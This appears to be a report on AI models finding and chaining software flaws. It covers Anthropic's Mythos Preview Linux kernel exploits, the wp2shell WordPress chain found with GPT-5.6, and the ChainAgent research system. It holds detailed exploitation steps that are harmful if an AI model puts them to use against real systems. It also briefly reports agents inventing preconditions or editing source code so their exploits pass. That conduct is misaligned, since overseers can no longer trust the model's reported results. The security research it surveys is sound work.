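| Out-of-bounds read in io_uring, an interface for reading and writing data | An ordinary account | The kernel's position and the address of the record of their rights |
| Out-of-bounds read in the kernel's key management | An ordinary account | The address of kernel memory whose contents they control |
| Use after free in epoll, which lets programs wait for several events at once | Both addresses and precise timing | The ability to write to an address they choose, but not to choose the value |

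The exploit writes an unpredictable value to a list of special permissions in the record of the attacker's rights, where each bit switches one permission on or off. The value comes from a counter, and about half of the counter's possible values switch on the permission to load code into the kernel. After a few writes, the attacker has that permission and can use it to become root. The exploit took about 20 seconds and needed no special permissions at the start.

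Claude and the Linux maintainers both rated the epoll flaw high. Anthropic gives no ratings for the two leaks. Carlini told the maintainers that any other bypass of address randomisation could replace the first leak, so a patch for that leak alone would stop an attacker only until they found another bypass. He wrote that he had verified the exploit's behaviour but did not fully understand how it worked.

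Anthropic's *ANT-2026-1BCAFJCC · torvalds/linux*, released on the same day, describes a Linux exploit that needed only one flaw, a use-after-free, to gain root on a standard pre-release version of Ubuntu 26. The exploit changes a setting at a predictable position within a reused piece of memory, which makes a read-only file writable. The attacker does not need to know any absolute address, so address randomisation offers no protection.

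An agent can also have all the parts of a chain and still fail to build a working exploit. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several Claude models 21 patched flaws in the Windows kernel. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 gained the ability to read and write any memory address and found a leak that defeated address randomisation, but it could not combine the two to take control. Mythos Preview completed eight exploits, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

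### A hundred known flaws

In April, Anthropic could not describe most of its Linux exploit chains because the flaws had no patches. To show in detail what Mythos Preview could do, the team turned to N-days, which are flaws that are already publicly known. They gave the model 100 memory errors reported in the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick out those that might be exploitable. It chose 40. The team then asked it to write a privilege escalation exploit for each one, using additional flaws if necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded without human help.

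At least a fifth of the flaws on the original list were therefore exploitable. The share could be higher, because nobody tried to exploit the other 60 and a failed attempt does not prove that a flaw is harmless. Carlini and colleagues do not report how many of the successful exploits combined several flaws, or how severe the flaws had seemed beforehand.

Memorization may also have helped the model with some of the exploits, since in a few cases it referred to published exploit walkthroughs. The team doubts that this explains the overall result, because the model wrote equally complex exploits for new flaws.

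Anthropic describes two of the exploits in full. The first uses a flaw in ipset, a Linux feature for managing sets of network addresses. An automated testing tool had classed the flaw as an out-of-bounds read because the tool flags only the first invalid access. The faulty code then also writes to the same location, so an attacker could change single bits of kernel memory.

Mythos Preview arranged memory so that one of those bits controlled whether a piece of memory was writable. It could not read the kernel's memory to check whether this had worked, so it used the flaw to clear the bits and watched whether its own program lost access to its data. Once it found the right place, it gave itself write access to the system's copy of a program that runs as root and replaced the start with its own code. This took half a day and cost under $1,000.

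Both published exploits need permission to change the system's network settings, which ordinary users do not have by default and most well-secured machines do not grant. Anthropic said it was reporting exploits of similar complexity that need no special permissions. The three-flaw chain it released in August is an example.

### From one byte to full control

The second published exploit starts with CVE-2024-47711, a use-after-free in the sockets that programs on the same Linux machine use to communicate. The flaw looks almost worthless because it lets an ordinary program read only one byte from a network buffer that the kernel has already freed.

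The kernel finds that byte by following an address stored in the old buffer. The model arranged for that buffer's memory to be reused as an area its own program could write to. It could then insert any address and read the byte stored there, and repeat this to read kernel memory byte by byte.

The next obstacle was hardened usercopy, a defence that checks data the kernel copies out to programs and blocks copies from most of the kernel's own records, including the records of users' rights. The model looked for useful information in areas that the defence does not block.

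One of these areas holds a table at a fixed address, and one of the table's entries revealed the kernel's randomised position. Another is the stack the kernel uses while handling a program's request. During each one-byte read, this stack briefly held the kernel's address for memory the model controlled. The model could therefore place forged data in that memory and know where the kernel would find it.

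It still could not change the kernel's own records without the second flaw, a use-after-free in the code that schedules outgoing network traffic. This flaw makes the kernel follow an address in freed memory and call whatever function is listed there. The attacker must supply the address of forged data, and the one-byte read had just provided that address.

The model copied the kernel's template for root's rights into its own memory. It then made the kernel pass the forged copy to the function that normally gives a process new rights, which left the process running as root. That function worked as intended, so it too served as a functional gadget. The exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

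Carlini and colleagues do not give a severity score for either flaw. They are certain that both published exploits work, because running them gives root access, but less certain that they understand every detail. They are not kernel developers, and they spent several days checking and writing up what the model had done.

### Attempts that failed and details still withheld

Mythos Preview also failed on targets other than remote Linux systems. It found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers' systems apart on a cloud provider's computers. The flaw let a customer's system write outside its own memory, but the model could not turn it into a working exploit. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, it found a 16-year-old flaw that the team thought was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

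In April, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found, so Anthropic withheld most of the details. Instead, it published hashes of the documents containing them. A hash is a short string computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but readers can use it to check later that the document has not changed. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developers.

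By 2 November, Anthropic's public CVE list included the FreeBSD remote exploit, the two-flaw FreeBSD chain and the two Linux exploits released in August. VulnCheck had complained in June that the FreeBSD remote flaw was missing from the list. Anthropic does not say whether the Linux chain is one of those it hashed in April. Outsiders still cannot check most of the "nearly a dozen" Linux chains.

The list also omits the browser chains. The longest chain that Carlini and colleagues mention used four flaws. In several browsers, the model found the read and write primitives and combined them without help. Staff then worked with it to make the results more severe. In one case, they added a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation, so that an attacker's web page could write directly to the kernel of a visitor's computer.

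### Exploitation as a test of severity

Trying to exploit a flaw can correct an earlier judgement of it, as it did with the FreeBSD and ipset flaws. In FreeBSD, the canary that a plausible reading of the code relied on was absent. In ipset, an automated tool had reported only the less dangerous half of the error.

The Windows experiment also tested expert predictions. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Xiao and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced a working proof of concept for 13 of those 14. Most of these proofs show only a crash, while Microsoft's ratings concern exploitation, so the result is weaker evidence against the ratings than it appears. There is stronger evidence in one case, where the model used a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely" to gain full control.

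Human reviewers' ratings are a weaker test than a working exploit, but they show where Claude's judgements are least reliable. In Anthropic's November comparison, outside security firms gave the same severity rating as Claude to 88% of the 1,868 findings. Most of that agreement was in the large "high" category. The firms agreed with only 170 (56%) of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings and rated the other findings lower. They also raised three of Claude's 34 "low" findings to critical.

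A working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous under the conditions of the test, but a failed attempt does not prove that the flaw is harmless, because the agent may have lacked time, skill or a still undiscovered second flaw to combine with the first.

### Tedious defences and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues conclude that common defences that make an exploit tedious but not impossible to write may soon protect much less than they used to. These defences work because skilled people have limited time, but a model can get through tedious steps quickly, and an attacker can run many copies at once. FreeBSD's limit on message length was one such obstacle, and Mythos Preview overcame it by sending six messages.

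Other defences are hard barriers, which an attacker cannot overcome with patience alone. Carlini and colleagues cite address randomisation and the rule that memory must not be both writable and executable as examples, and recommend keeping both. In the previous section's formula for repeated attempts, a tedious defence lowers p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, but an attacker can compensate by trying more often. A hard barrier brings p close to zero for anyone who lacks specific information or a specific ability.

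Address randomisation can still be called a hard barrier, even though Mythos Preview often got past it, because each time the model needed a leak, which usually meant another flaw. Its strength therefore depends on leaks being scarce. If models make leaks easy to find, address randomisation will also start to look like a defence that only makes attacks tedious. Hardened usercopy is harder to classify. It kept the model from reading the records most useful to it, but the areas it left readable contained enough to work around this restriction.

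The failure to exploit Linux remotely is the best evidence that layered defences still work. A likely reason is that a remote attacker can do little except send data and wait for a reply, while a local attacker can run programs on the machine, arrange its memory and observe what happens, as the successful exploits did throughout. However, the result dates from spring 2026, and Anthropic has since introduced newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.1.

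## The WordPress chain found with GPT-5.6

In July 2026, Adam Kues of the security firm Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a chain of flaws in WordPress, which is software for building and running websites. The chain let an anonymous visitor take over a standard WordPress site. The model came with a $200 subscription and was not restricted like Mythos Preview. Beardslee (2026), in *One missing array element inside wp2shell*, estimates that roughly 43% of all sites run on WordPress.

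The chain, which Searchlight named wp2shell, is better documented than the earlier cases. Both flaws have official severity scores, Kues has published every step, other researchers have rebuilt the exploit, and attackers have used it.

### The search

Kues had read that the model had solved the Cycle Double Cover conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, and that OpenAI had published the prompt. He thought the prompt might also suit security research, so he adapted it, as he recounts in Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026).

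He gave the model the latest stable WordPress source code and told it that the code contained a way for a visitor without an account to run code on the server, though he did not know whether this was true. The model could use up to four agents at once and had to spend at least six hours before giving up. A lead agent kept track of the approaches and moved agents away from crowded or stalled ones, while other agents tried to refute each finding. Cloudflare had found that a coding agent tends to pursue one idea at a time, and these rules counteract that tendency.

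Kues removed the project's change history and told the agents not to look for hints in it or online. He let them download the source code of software that WordPress depends on. In his experience, models tend to look up an unfamiliar function when they would learn more by reading its code.

When he came back, the model had reported an SQL injection that worked without an account. Kues doubted it, because WordPress had not had a serious flaw of that kind this decade. He installed a fresh copy on a remote server and asked the model to steal the administrator's email address, which it did within a couple of minutes. He then asked whether an attacker could use the injection to run code on the server. About four hours later, the model had found a reliable way to gain administrator rights without cracking a password.

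### Ten hours and $25

Kues estimates that the work took just over ten hours and cost about $25. It used half of his weekly allowance on a $200 monthly subscription, which comes to about $50 a week.

The $25 is a share of a flat fee, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* and a later summary by Searchlight Cyber both describe it as the cost of computing. The computing may have cost OpenAI more or less. The figure also leaves out Kues's time and, like the $50 figure for the run that found Anthropic's OpenBSD crash, covers only a search that succeeded. It is still far less than the $500,000 that, according to Kues, exploit brokers pay for a way to run code on WordPress sites.

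### Two flaws that work together

CVE-2026-60137 is the SQL injection. A request for a list of WordPress posts can exclude certain authors by their ID numbers. If the IDs arrive as a list, the code makes sure that each one is a number. If they arrive as a single piece of text, the code copies that text into the database command unchanged. A visitor normally can't send such text, because an earlier check accepts only a list of numbers.

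CVE-2026-63030 lets a request get past that earlier check. Since 2020, programs have been able to send WordPress several requests in one batch. WordPress checks them all before carrying any out. It keeps the results of the checks in one list and the code that will handle each request in another, and matches the two by position. But a malformed request added an entry only to the first list, so every later entry in the second list was one place too early. As a result, WordPress checked a later request by the rules for that request but passed it to the code meant for the next one in the batch.

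Another obstacle was that batches accept only requests that change something, and listing posts only reads data. The model found that WordPress enforces this restriction in the same round of checks that the flaw bypasses. It put one batch inside another and used the flaw twice, first to get a read request accepted and then to get unchecked text into the database command.

The batch flaw is much newer than the batch feature. Tenable's *wp2shell (CVE-2026-63030, CVE-2026-60137)* (2026) traces the flaw to WordPress 6.9 and the injection to 6.8. The full chain therefore works only on versions 6.9.0 to 6.9.4 and 7.0.0 to 7.0.1. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) dates the first affected release to December 2025, so the chain had existed for about seven months when Kues found it.

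### What the 9.8 describes

WPScan, which assigned the CVE numbers, rated the injection 5.9, or medium severity. WPScan's *CVE-2026-60137* (2026) describes an attack that works when a plugin (an add-on) or a theme passes unchecked text to the vulnerable code. That condition probably explains why WPScan rated the attack's complexity as high.

The batch flaw's severity score of 9.8 describes the whole chain, not that flaw alone. WPScan's *CVE-2026-63030* (2026) names both the batch confusion and the SQL injection in its title and says that an attacker could run code by combining them. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63030* (2026), an attacker without an account cannot run code with either flaw alone.

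The batch flaw has no official score of its own. *wp2shell (weekend to shell edition)* (2026) reports that testers using it without the injection could list users and posts but not create an account, and calls the result "not very impactful".

Other analysts scored the flaws differently. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added its own scores to the official records, and the security company Wordfence published a third set in *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026).

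| Flaw | WPScan | CISA | Wordfence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-60137, SQL injection | 5.9 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-63030, batch confusion | 9.8 | 7.5 | 9.8 |

CISA rated the injection as more severe than the batch flaw, while WPScan rated them the other way around. A government advisory from NCSC Ireland, *Multiple Vulnerabilities in WordPress Core* (2026), lists the same scores as CISA.

The injection's three scores differ because of two of the analyst's decisions. Under version 3 of CVSS, changing the attack complexity from high to low raises the score from 5.9 to 7.5, and adding a serious loss of integrity raises it to 9.1. The chain justifies both changes because the batch flaw makes the injection easy to reach and the later steps let an attacker change data as well as read it.

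WordPress (2026) credits a team of three other researchers, TF1T, dtro and haongo, with reporting the injection that the model found. It credits Kues with the combination of flaws that leads to code execution.

### From reading the database to running the site

Reading a site's database does not normally give an attacker control of the site. Kues first thought of stealing passwords or reset codes, but WordPress stores only hashes of them. The model used a different method that relied mostly on functional gadgets.

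| Link | What the attacker needed | What it gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Batch confusion | Access over the internet to a site with an affected version | A request that avoids the usual checks |
| SQL injection | Such a request | The ability to read the database and forge the results of a query |
| Caching | Forged query results | Invented posts that WordPress treats as real during one request |
| Embeds | An invented post with embedded content | Real database records, in which the attacker can forge everything except the text |
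| Loop repair | One of those records, with a forged parent that creates a loop | Control of the text too |
| Saved theme changes | A complete forged record | Administrator rights for a moment |
| Hooks | Those rights and another forged record | A second run of the same batch, with administrator rights |
| Account creation | A request for a new administrator in that batch | A lasting administrator account |
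| Plugin upload | That account | Remote code execution with the web server's rights |

The model used an SQL injection to make the database return posts that did not exist. WordPress keeps a copy of each post in memory while it handles a request to avoid fetching the post twice. It therefore treated the forged posts as real until the request ended.

The attacker could use embeds to turn some of these temporary forgeries into permanent records. When a post links to other content, WordPress can display that content inside the post and save the result in its database, so an embed in a forged post created a real record. The attacker could then use the injection again to forge the in-memory copy of that record. When WordPress refreshed the saved embed, it wrote most of the forged details to the database but supplied its own text.

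WordPress's repair of page loops removed that last restriction. WordPress pages can have parent pages, and a page that was its own ancestor could put the software in an endless loop. When WordPress finds such a loop, it removes the parent and saves the page again. That save also takes the text from memory, so the attacker could forge the whole record.

The attacker used this ability to forge a saved theme change. WordPress records who made each drafted change to a site's appearance and briefly takes on that person's rights when it applies it. The forged record named the administrator and had a publication date in the past, so WordPress applied the change immediately, with the administrator's rights.

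The administrator rights lasted only while WordPress was applying the change. The model exploited them through hooks, which let plugins respond to events such as the publication of a post. WordPress builds the names of some events from details of the post, which the attacker could forge to trigger the internal event that starts processing a request. WordPress then ran the original batch again with administrator rights. The batch's request to create a new administrator, which had failed the first time, now succeeded.

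The 7.0.2 update changed only three files, which handle requests and build database queries. It blocked the attack's entry point but did not rework embeds, saved theme changes or loop repair. Another flaw that let an attacker forge posts might have made those features useful to attackers again.

Kues said that the attack "has no preconditions" on a standard installation. That is true of the default settings, but Rapid7 cites a Cloudflare finding that the vulnerable code is reachable when a site has no persistent object cache, which keeps copies of data between requests. A standard installation does not have one.

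### What Kues did and what the model did

Kues chose WordPress, set the goal and wrote the instructions, which mentioned that the model might have to combine several flaws. He set up the live server and asked the model to go beyond the injection. The model found both flaws, combined them and worked out how to gain administrator rights.

Kues spent the next day working out how the exploit worked and preparing a report for WordPress. He says he took much longer to understand the exploit than the four hours the model had needed to write it. He thinks models are still poor at deciding which products to investigate, how long to continue and when to change direction.

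### Invented preconditions

Kues asked for an attack on a typical installation because, in his experience, models sometimes "cheat" by choosing a very unlikely configuration or inventing preconditions that an attacker could not meet. The resulting exploit may work in the agent's test because the agent has set up the missing condition itself. Cloudflare saw a cruder version of this when agents edited the source code to make their exploits work.

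Chains are especially vulnerable to this failure because one false precondition can make every later step useless. Reviewers also have more assumptions to check in a long chain.

Clear instructions may make the failure less common, but they cannot rule it out. The live test was better evidence because Kues had installed the server himself with standard settings, so the injection could not have depended on something the model had set up.

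Some of the public exploits that followed also had an unrealistic precondition. An exploit from Saturday 18 July could run code only if the database could write a file to the web server. *wp2shell (weekend to shell edition)* calls this a misconfiguration that attackers are unlikely to encounter. A version released on Sunday avoided this requirement by creating an administrator account instead. Anyone who tested a normal site with only Saturday's exploit could have concluded that the site was safe from code execution.

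### Could a person have done it in ten hours?

Kues writes with "complete confidence" that no researcher could have found and completed the chain in ten hours without AI. He is not sure anyone could have completed it in that time even starting with the original flaw. Nobody has tested this. Infosecurity Magazine estimates that a person would have needed "weeks, if not months", but doesn't explain why.

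The exploit's complexity supports Kues, as does the time he needed to understand it. WordPress's record is little evidence of how hard these flaws were to find, even though Wordfence says this was the first critical flaw of its kind in the core software in nearly a decade. Researchers had had only about seven months to find the full chain, although TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* refers to more than twenty years of scrutiny and says the bug had been there "the whole time". Three researchers did find the injection, but WordPress does not say how long they took or whether they used AI.

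Kues reports that two other firms, Calif and Hacktron, reproduced the full chain over the weekend after the patch came out. This doesn't settle the question either, because they had more than ten hours, could study the patch to see where the flaws were, and may have used AI. Tenable attributes the rapid appearance of public exploits to AI tools, but it cites as confirmation Kues's ten-hour claim, which is about the original discovery.

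The comparison also depends on how one counts the time. Four agents working throughout the ten hours would have done forty agent-hours of work. A fair comparison might therefore be between the model and a team of four.

The evidence better supports a more modest claim than Kues's about speed, though Kues may well be right. PentesterLab (2026) points out that a person could reasonably have classified the batch flaw as a way round an access check and moved on. It suggests that agents' main advantage may be making it affordable to keep investigating. TrustedSec similarly argues that a human could have seen what the model saw, but that one person can now apply this kind of attention cheaply and repeatedly.

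### From patch to attack

WordPress released its patches on Friday 17 July and forced automatic updates where it could. Searchlight withheld the technical details so that site owners could update over the weekend. But anyone could compare the old and new code to see what had changed.

Attacks began the same day. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), which draws on observations by the security firm Patchstack, puts the first about 90 minutes after the release. Other companies saw attacks later on their own networks. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records the first probe at 23:29 UTC and the first clear attempt at SQL injection 13 minutes later. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* (2026) records the first probe of its decoy systems at 08:12 UTC on Saturday. By midnight, thousands of attempts were arriving within a few hours.

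Working exploits spread almost as quickly. CybelAngel's *4 Things we Learned About WP2Shell This Week* reports that VulnCheck had verified more than two dozen different public proofs of concept by Sunday. Many were incomplete. According to the University of Toronto's *CanSSOC advisory* (2026), most early versions achieved only SQL injection on standard sites, but later ones could run code.

Searchlight published the full details on Monday 20 July. The next day, CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. According to UT Austin RSOC, federal agencies had three days to deal with the batch flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-60137 Detail* (2026) gives a deadline of 4 August for the injection flaw, two weeks after it was listed. On sites vulnerable to the full chain, the same update fixed both flaws.

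Most of the early traffic came from scanners looking for vulnerable sites. ELLIO recorded more than 11,500 sessions from 241 internet addresses between 18 and 21 July. Only about 20 of them included an attempt to create an administrator account. Those attempts followed the same basic route as the model's exploit, through forged posts, a saved theme change and a second run of the batch. Two other sessions involved an attempt to write a file to the server, and the one ELLIO describes in detail failed.

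Patchstack blocked more than 65,000 attempts to exploit the chain in the days after disclosure (Jong, 2026, *Ninety minutes*). Wordfence later reported blocking more than 11 million, counting only attempts against customers who had its paid firewall rule. Even so, Wordfence saw no surge in compromised sites or requests for help.

Wordfence credits the forced updates, the cooperation with hosting companies, and the chain's discovery only two major releases after it became possible. *Weekend to shell* reports that WordPress's forced updates patched the testers' deliberately vulnerable sites about two hours after they set them up.

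Some attacks succeeded. Wiz found attackers installing lasting backdoors on vulnerable servers, and Tenable reports that the security firm Hexastrike helped respond to several confirmed attacks. The more than 100 unauthorised administrator accounts that UT Austin RSOC mentions were on decoy systems run by the security firm watchTowr, not on real victims' sites.

### From the website to the whole machine

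An attacker who controls WordPress can run code in PHP, the language WordPress is written in, but does not necessarily control the server. An administrator can prevent PHP from starting other programs or writing files. In August, Calif published an extension of the chain that gets past these limits and gives full control of the server.

*The WordPress Chain Massacre* (Ryan A., 2026) describes two additional steps. The first requires the ability to run PHP code, which wp2shell provides. It uses a memory error in PHP to escape PHP's restrictions, which lets the attacker run programs directly on the server. The second uses Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that became public in 2026, to go from the web server's limited rights to root. The account gives no severity score for either flaw. Calif released the exploit with a test system on which others could run it.

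Calif built the extension in under an hour with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ryan A. estimates that a skilled person would usually have needed a few weeks. The task differed from Kues's open-ended search because the team knew the main parts in advance. It had already analysed the PHP error, and any similar Linux flaw could have replaced Copy Fail. The team had also built a comparable WordPress chain using flaws from 2009.

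Ryan A. concludes that expertise still matters, because someone has to know what is possible before they can direct the model. Calif's researchers gained that knowledge through years of doing the work by hand. Ryan A. does not know how newcomers will gain it if models do the work for them.

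## A search that builds chains from preconditions: ChainAgent

Kues gave his agents a goal and some ground rules but left the method of searching for a chain to the model. ChainAgent, a system that researchers in China described in November 2026, follows an explicit search procedure. It reads the source code of PHP web applications and looks for whatever an unfinished chain still needs.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how real chains fit together before they built ChainAgent. They started with 7,251 public exploit scripts and test templates from three repositories, including Metasploit, a widely used framework for running known exploits. A language model broke each one into steps, and the researchers checked the steps against the original. They kept only the ones where an earlier step made a later one possible, which left 386 chains.

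### What 386 real chains have in common

In 366 of the chains (94.8%), the attacker ends up running code or commands on the server. The attacker ends up reading data in another 14, gaining someone else's rights in five, and changing data in one. The choice of repositories probably inflates the 94.8% figure, because people who write exploits for a framework like Metasploit usually want control of the target.

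Most chains are short. The 386 chains have 857 components in total, an average of just over two each. The components are 808 flaws and 49 functional gadgets. Each gadget belongs to a different chain, so 12.7% of the chains use one.

One of those chains attacks FreePBX, software for running telephone systems. A flaw in it, CVE-2025-57819, lets an attacker without an account add records to the database through SQL injection. The injection can't run commands on the server by itself, but FreePBX keeps its scheduled tasks in the same database and regularly runs them. An attacker can therefore add a task containing a command, and the scheduler will run it.

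Wang and colleagues also recorded what connects each step to the next. The most common link between two flaws is a credential, such as a password, access key or session token, which accounts for 190 of 422 links (45%). One flaw reveals the credential, and the next is in a part of the application that requires a login. Files are second, with 83 links. In 29 of the 49 links from a flaw to a gadget, the attacker changes the application's configuration, and the application then acts on the new setting.

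The researchers found no types of flaw that always went together, so a defender can't rely on looking for fixed pairs in a scanner's report. SQL injection appeared next to authentication flaws in some chains and file-handling flaws in others, since an attacker may use it to steal a password from one application and to write a file to disk in another. Path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, appeared next to more than ten other types. Two flaws fit together when the first gives the attacker control of something the second requires, and a defender can't tell that from the names of the flaw types.

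### Preconditions and capabilities

ChainAgent therefore describes each component n, whether a flaw or a gadget, by its set of preconditions, P(n), and its set of capabilities, C(n). "Capabilities" is the researchers' word for primitives, and it covers what an attacker gains from gadgets as well as flaws. Each entry names an object, an operation and any restrictions, for example "write a file, but only in the uploads folder".

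A link runs from component u to component v when at least one capability of u satisfies at least one precondition of v:

M(u, v) = {(c, p) : c ∈ C(u), p ∈ P(v), c satisfies p}

u → v exists if M(u, v) is not empty

The attacker's goal is also a node in the graph. Its precondition is the ability the attacker ultimately wants, such as running code on the server.

The hard part of the definition is deciding when an effect "satisfies" a precondition. In older planning systems, both come from a fixed vocabulary, so a program can match them mechanically. ChainAgent writes them in ordinary language and has a language model judge whether they match. This lets it describe the peculiarities of any application, but the model can misjudge a match. Suppose one flaw lets an attacker upload a file and another needs a file that the server will run as PHP. The two appear to match, but they don't if the application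 adds ".txt" to the name of every upload.

A link to v requires only one of v's preconditions to be satisfied, even if v has three others that nothing satisfies. A path through the graph is therefore only a candidate chain until something satisfies every precondition along it.

### Searching from both ends

An invented example shows how the search works. A choir has a website written in PHP, with these four components among its code:

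| Component | Kind | What the attacker needs | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page preview | Flaw | Administrator access, and a file on the server containing their code | Remote code execution |
| Error log | Gadget | Access to the public site | A file on the server containing text they chose |
| Message archive | Flaw | Access to the public site | The ability to read every email the site sends |
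| Password reset | Gadget | The ability to read an account holder's email from the site | Access to that person's account |

At the start, ChainAgent has found none of them. Its graph contains only the goal of running code on the choir's server, so it creates one task to find a flaw that allows this and another to find a gadget that does. An agent working on the first task inspects the places where the site loads or runs files and finds that the page preview will run any file the user names. It infers from the surrounding code that the user must be an administrator and that the attacker's code must already be in a file on the server.

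Agents then work backwards from those two preconditions. To find a source for the file, one agent looks at features that write visitors' text to disk and finds the error log, which records failed searches word for word. To find a source for administrator access, another looks for places where the site might reveal credentials. It finds the message archive, which the site shows without checking who requested it. The archive looks promising, although most of its emails are about rehearsals.

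ChainAgent now searches forwards. For each new capability, it looks for a gadget that could turn it into a more useful one. If it can read the site's emails, for example, it looks for features that send something valuable by email and finds the password reset, which completes the chain. The attacker requests a reset for the administrator, reads the link in the archive and logs in. They then enter a piece of code as a search term, which ends up in the error log, and open the log in the page preview.

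Whenever an agent finds a component, ChainAgent compares it with every other component in the graph and adds any links, in either direction. It records completed tasks to avoid repeating them, and stops when no new tasks remain. The forward search looks only for gadgets, so only a backward search can find a flaw that could exploit a new capability.

The study of 386 chains supplies hints for both directions. If a step needs credentials, the hints suggest looking for SQL injection or information leaks. If a flaw lets an attacker change a setting, they suggest checking the code that reads that setting. Without hints, an agent looking for gadgets would have to consider almost every feature of the application, because a gadget contains no mistake to make it stand out.

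A final agent works back from the goal and assembles the chains. When several flaws supply the same precondition, it chooses the one that assumes the least about the attacker. It lists any precondition without a source as an entry assumption. A model can still invent preconditions, as Kues had seen models do, but the list shows a reviewer what to check. The WordPress chain would also fit this scheme. The batch flaw supplied the unchecked request that the SQL injection needed, and gadgets provided most of the remaining steps.

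### Attack graphs built from known flaws

The idea of linking attack steps by their preconditions is decades old. An attack graph represents a network as a set of conditions, such as "the attacker controls the web server", connected by the actions that lead from one to another. *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) credits Phillips and Swiler with introducing the idea and later researchers with automating it.

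*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a classic system of the same name, built at Princeton. A scanner lists the known flaws on each machine, a public database supplies their effects, and the administrator adds the network's layout and access rules. MulVAL then applies 24 general rules until they produce no new conclusions. One rule is that an attacker who can reach a program with a suitable flaw can run code with that program's rights. In one worked example, the attacker takes over a web server, uses it to reach a file server, and replaces programs there that people later run on their workstations. The final step relies on ordinary file sharing, so it is effectively a functional gadget, although MulVAL doesn't use that term.

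MulVAL could analyse a network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds because its input already contained all the information about flaws. That information was often too coarse for subtle chains, because the database did not record exactly what an attacker could read or change. MulVAL therefore had no rules for flaws that only leaked or altered data, so it left out small leaks like the ones Mythos Preview used against address randomisation.

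Later systems use AI planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. *ChainReactor* (De Pasquale, Grishchenko and colleagues) combines known flaws with harmless actions to gain greater rights on a single machine. It found previously unreported chains on 20 of the 681 real cloud machines tested. *ALFA-Chains* (Tulla, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) chains known exploits across whole networks. On a small test network built to contain one chain, its planner found 12 others, and the researchers carried out one of these by hand to confirm that it worked. On a network of 200 machines, the fastest planner found a chain in about three seconds.

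Planning is quick, but Tulla and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a complete description of the network and correct labels for the exploits. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to help with the labels. On a sample of 100 exploits that they had labelled themselves, it correctly identified the rights an attacker would gain only 75% of the time.

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, showed that such errors can make predictions badly wrong. They had two teams attack the networks of eight fictitious organisations, 199 machines in all, and compared the results with MulVAL's predictions. Within two days, the attackers broke into 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise. They were more than three times as likely to break into these machines as into those classed as vulnerable. The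 researchers mainly blamed inaccurate scanner results and the way MulVAL interpreted them.

Attack graphs can deal with unknown flaws to some extent. An administrator using MulVAL can add an imaginary flaw to any program and check whether the network would still be safe. On a network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, Ou and colleagues tested every possible single flaw in 12 seconds and every pair in 273 seconds. These tests show where an unknown flaw would do damage, but not whether one exists. ChainAgent goes further and searches the code for a flaw that would fill the gap in a chain.

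Other researchers have used language models to build the older kind of graph. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) describes a pipeline that converts scanner results into MulVAL's format and was tested on 54 web security tasks. The pipeline was fast enough to be practical, but its graphs were not complete or precise enough to guide an agent reliably. Dos Santos connected a coding agent to a graph database, and one query returned an eight-step attack path. That test was a single run on an artificial network whose flaws were already in the database, so it gives little evidence of how well an agent could find them.

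### How much ChainAgent found

Wang and colleagues tested ChainAgent on 15 PHP applications of 3,900 to 273,800 lines of code, including WordPress and Joomla. The goal was always remote code execution. They compared ChainAgent with OpenAI's Codex, running both with the same three language models. They also ran Codex with GPT-5.4, the model OpenAI recommended for it.

| Tool and model | Relevant components found, of 307 | Links recovered among those found | Tokens (millions) | Hours |
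|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainAgent, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 129 (42%) | 185 of 223 (83%) | 447 | 7.5 |
| ChainAgent, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 132 (43%) | 107 of 162 (66%) | 1,417 | 35.9 |
| ChainAgent, GLM-5.3-Flash | 137 (45%) | 90 of 151 (60%) | 888 | 28.7 |
| Codex, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 77 (25%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 218 | 3.0 |
| Codex, Qwen-3.8-Flash | 115 (37%) | 44 of 109 (40%) | 172 | 9.0 |
| Codex, GLM-5.3-Flash | 55 (18%) | 23 of 38 (61%) | 110 | 8.1 |
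| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 40 (13%) | 8 of 18 (44%) | 115 | 8.7 |

In the best run, shown in the first row, ChainAgent found 129 of the 307 components (flaws and gadgets) that the researchers knew lay on some path to code execution, or 42%. Those 129 components had 223 genuine links among them, and ChainAgent recovered 185 of these, or 83%. The 83% doesn't count links to the 178 components it missed.

The 83% is a share of the links between components that ChainAgent found, not of all the links. A tool that found just two components and the one link between them would score 100%. The measure is still useful because it separates an agent's ability to find components from its ability to link them. ChainAgent with DeepSeek was good at linking the components it found, but it missed more than half of all the components.

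The GLM run found more components than the DeepSeek run but recovered half as many links. One reason is that 21 of its 137 components had no genuine link to another component from the same run, compared with 5 of 129 in the DeepSeek run.

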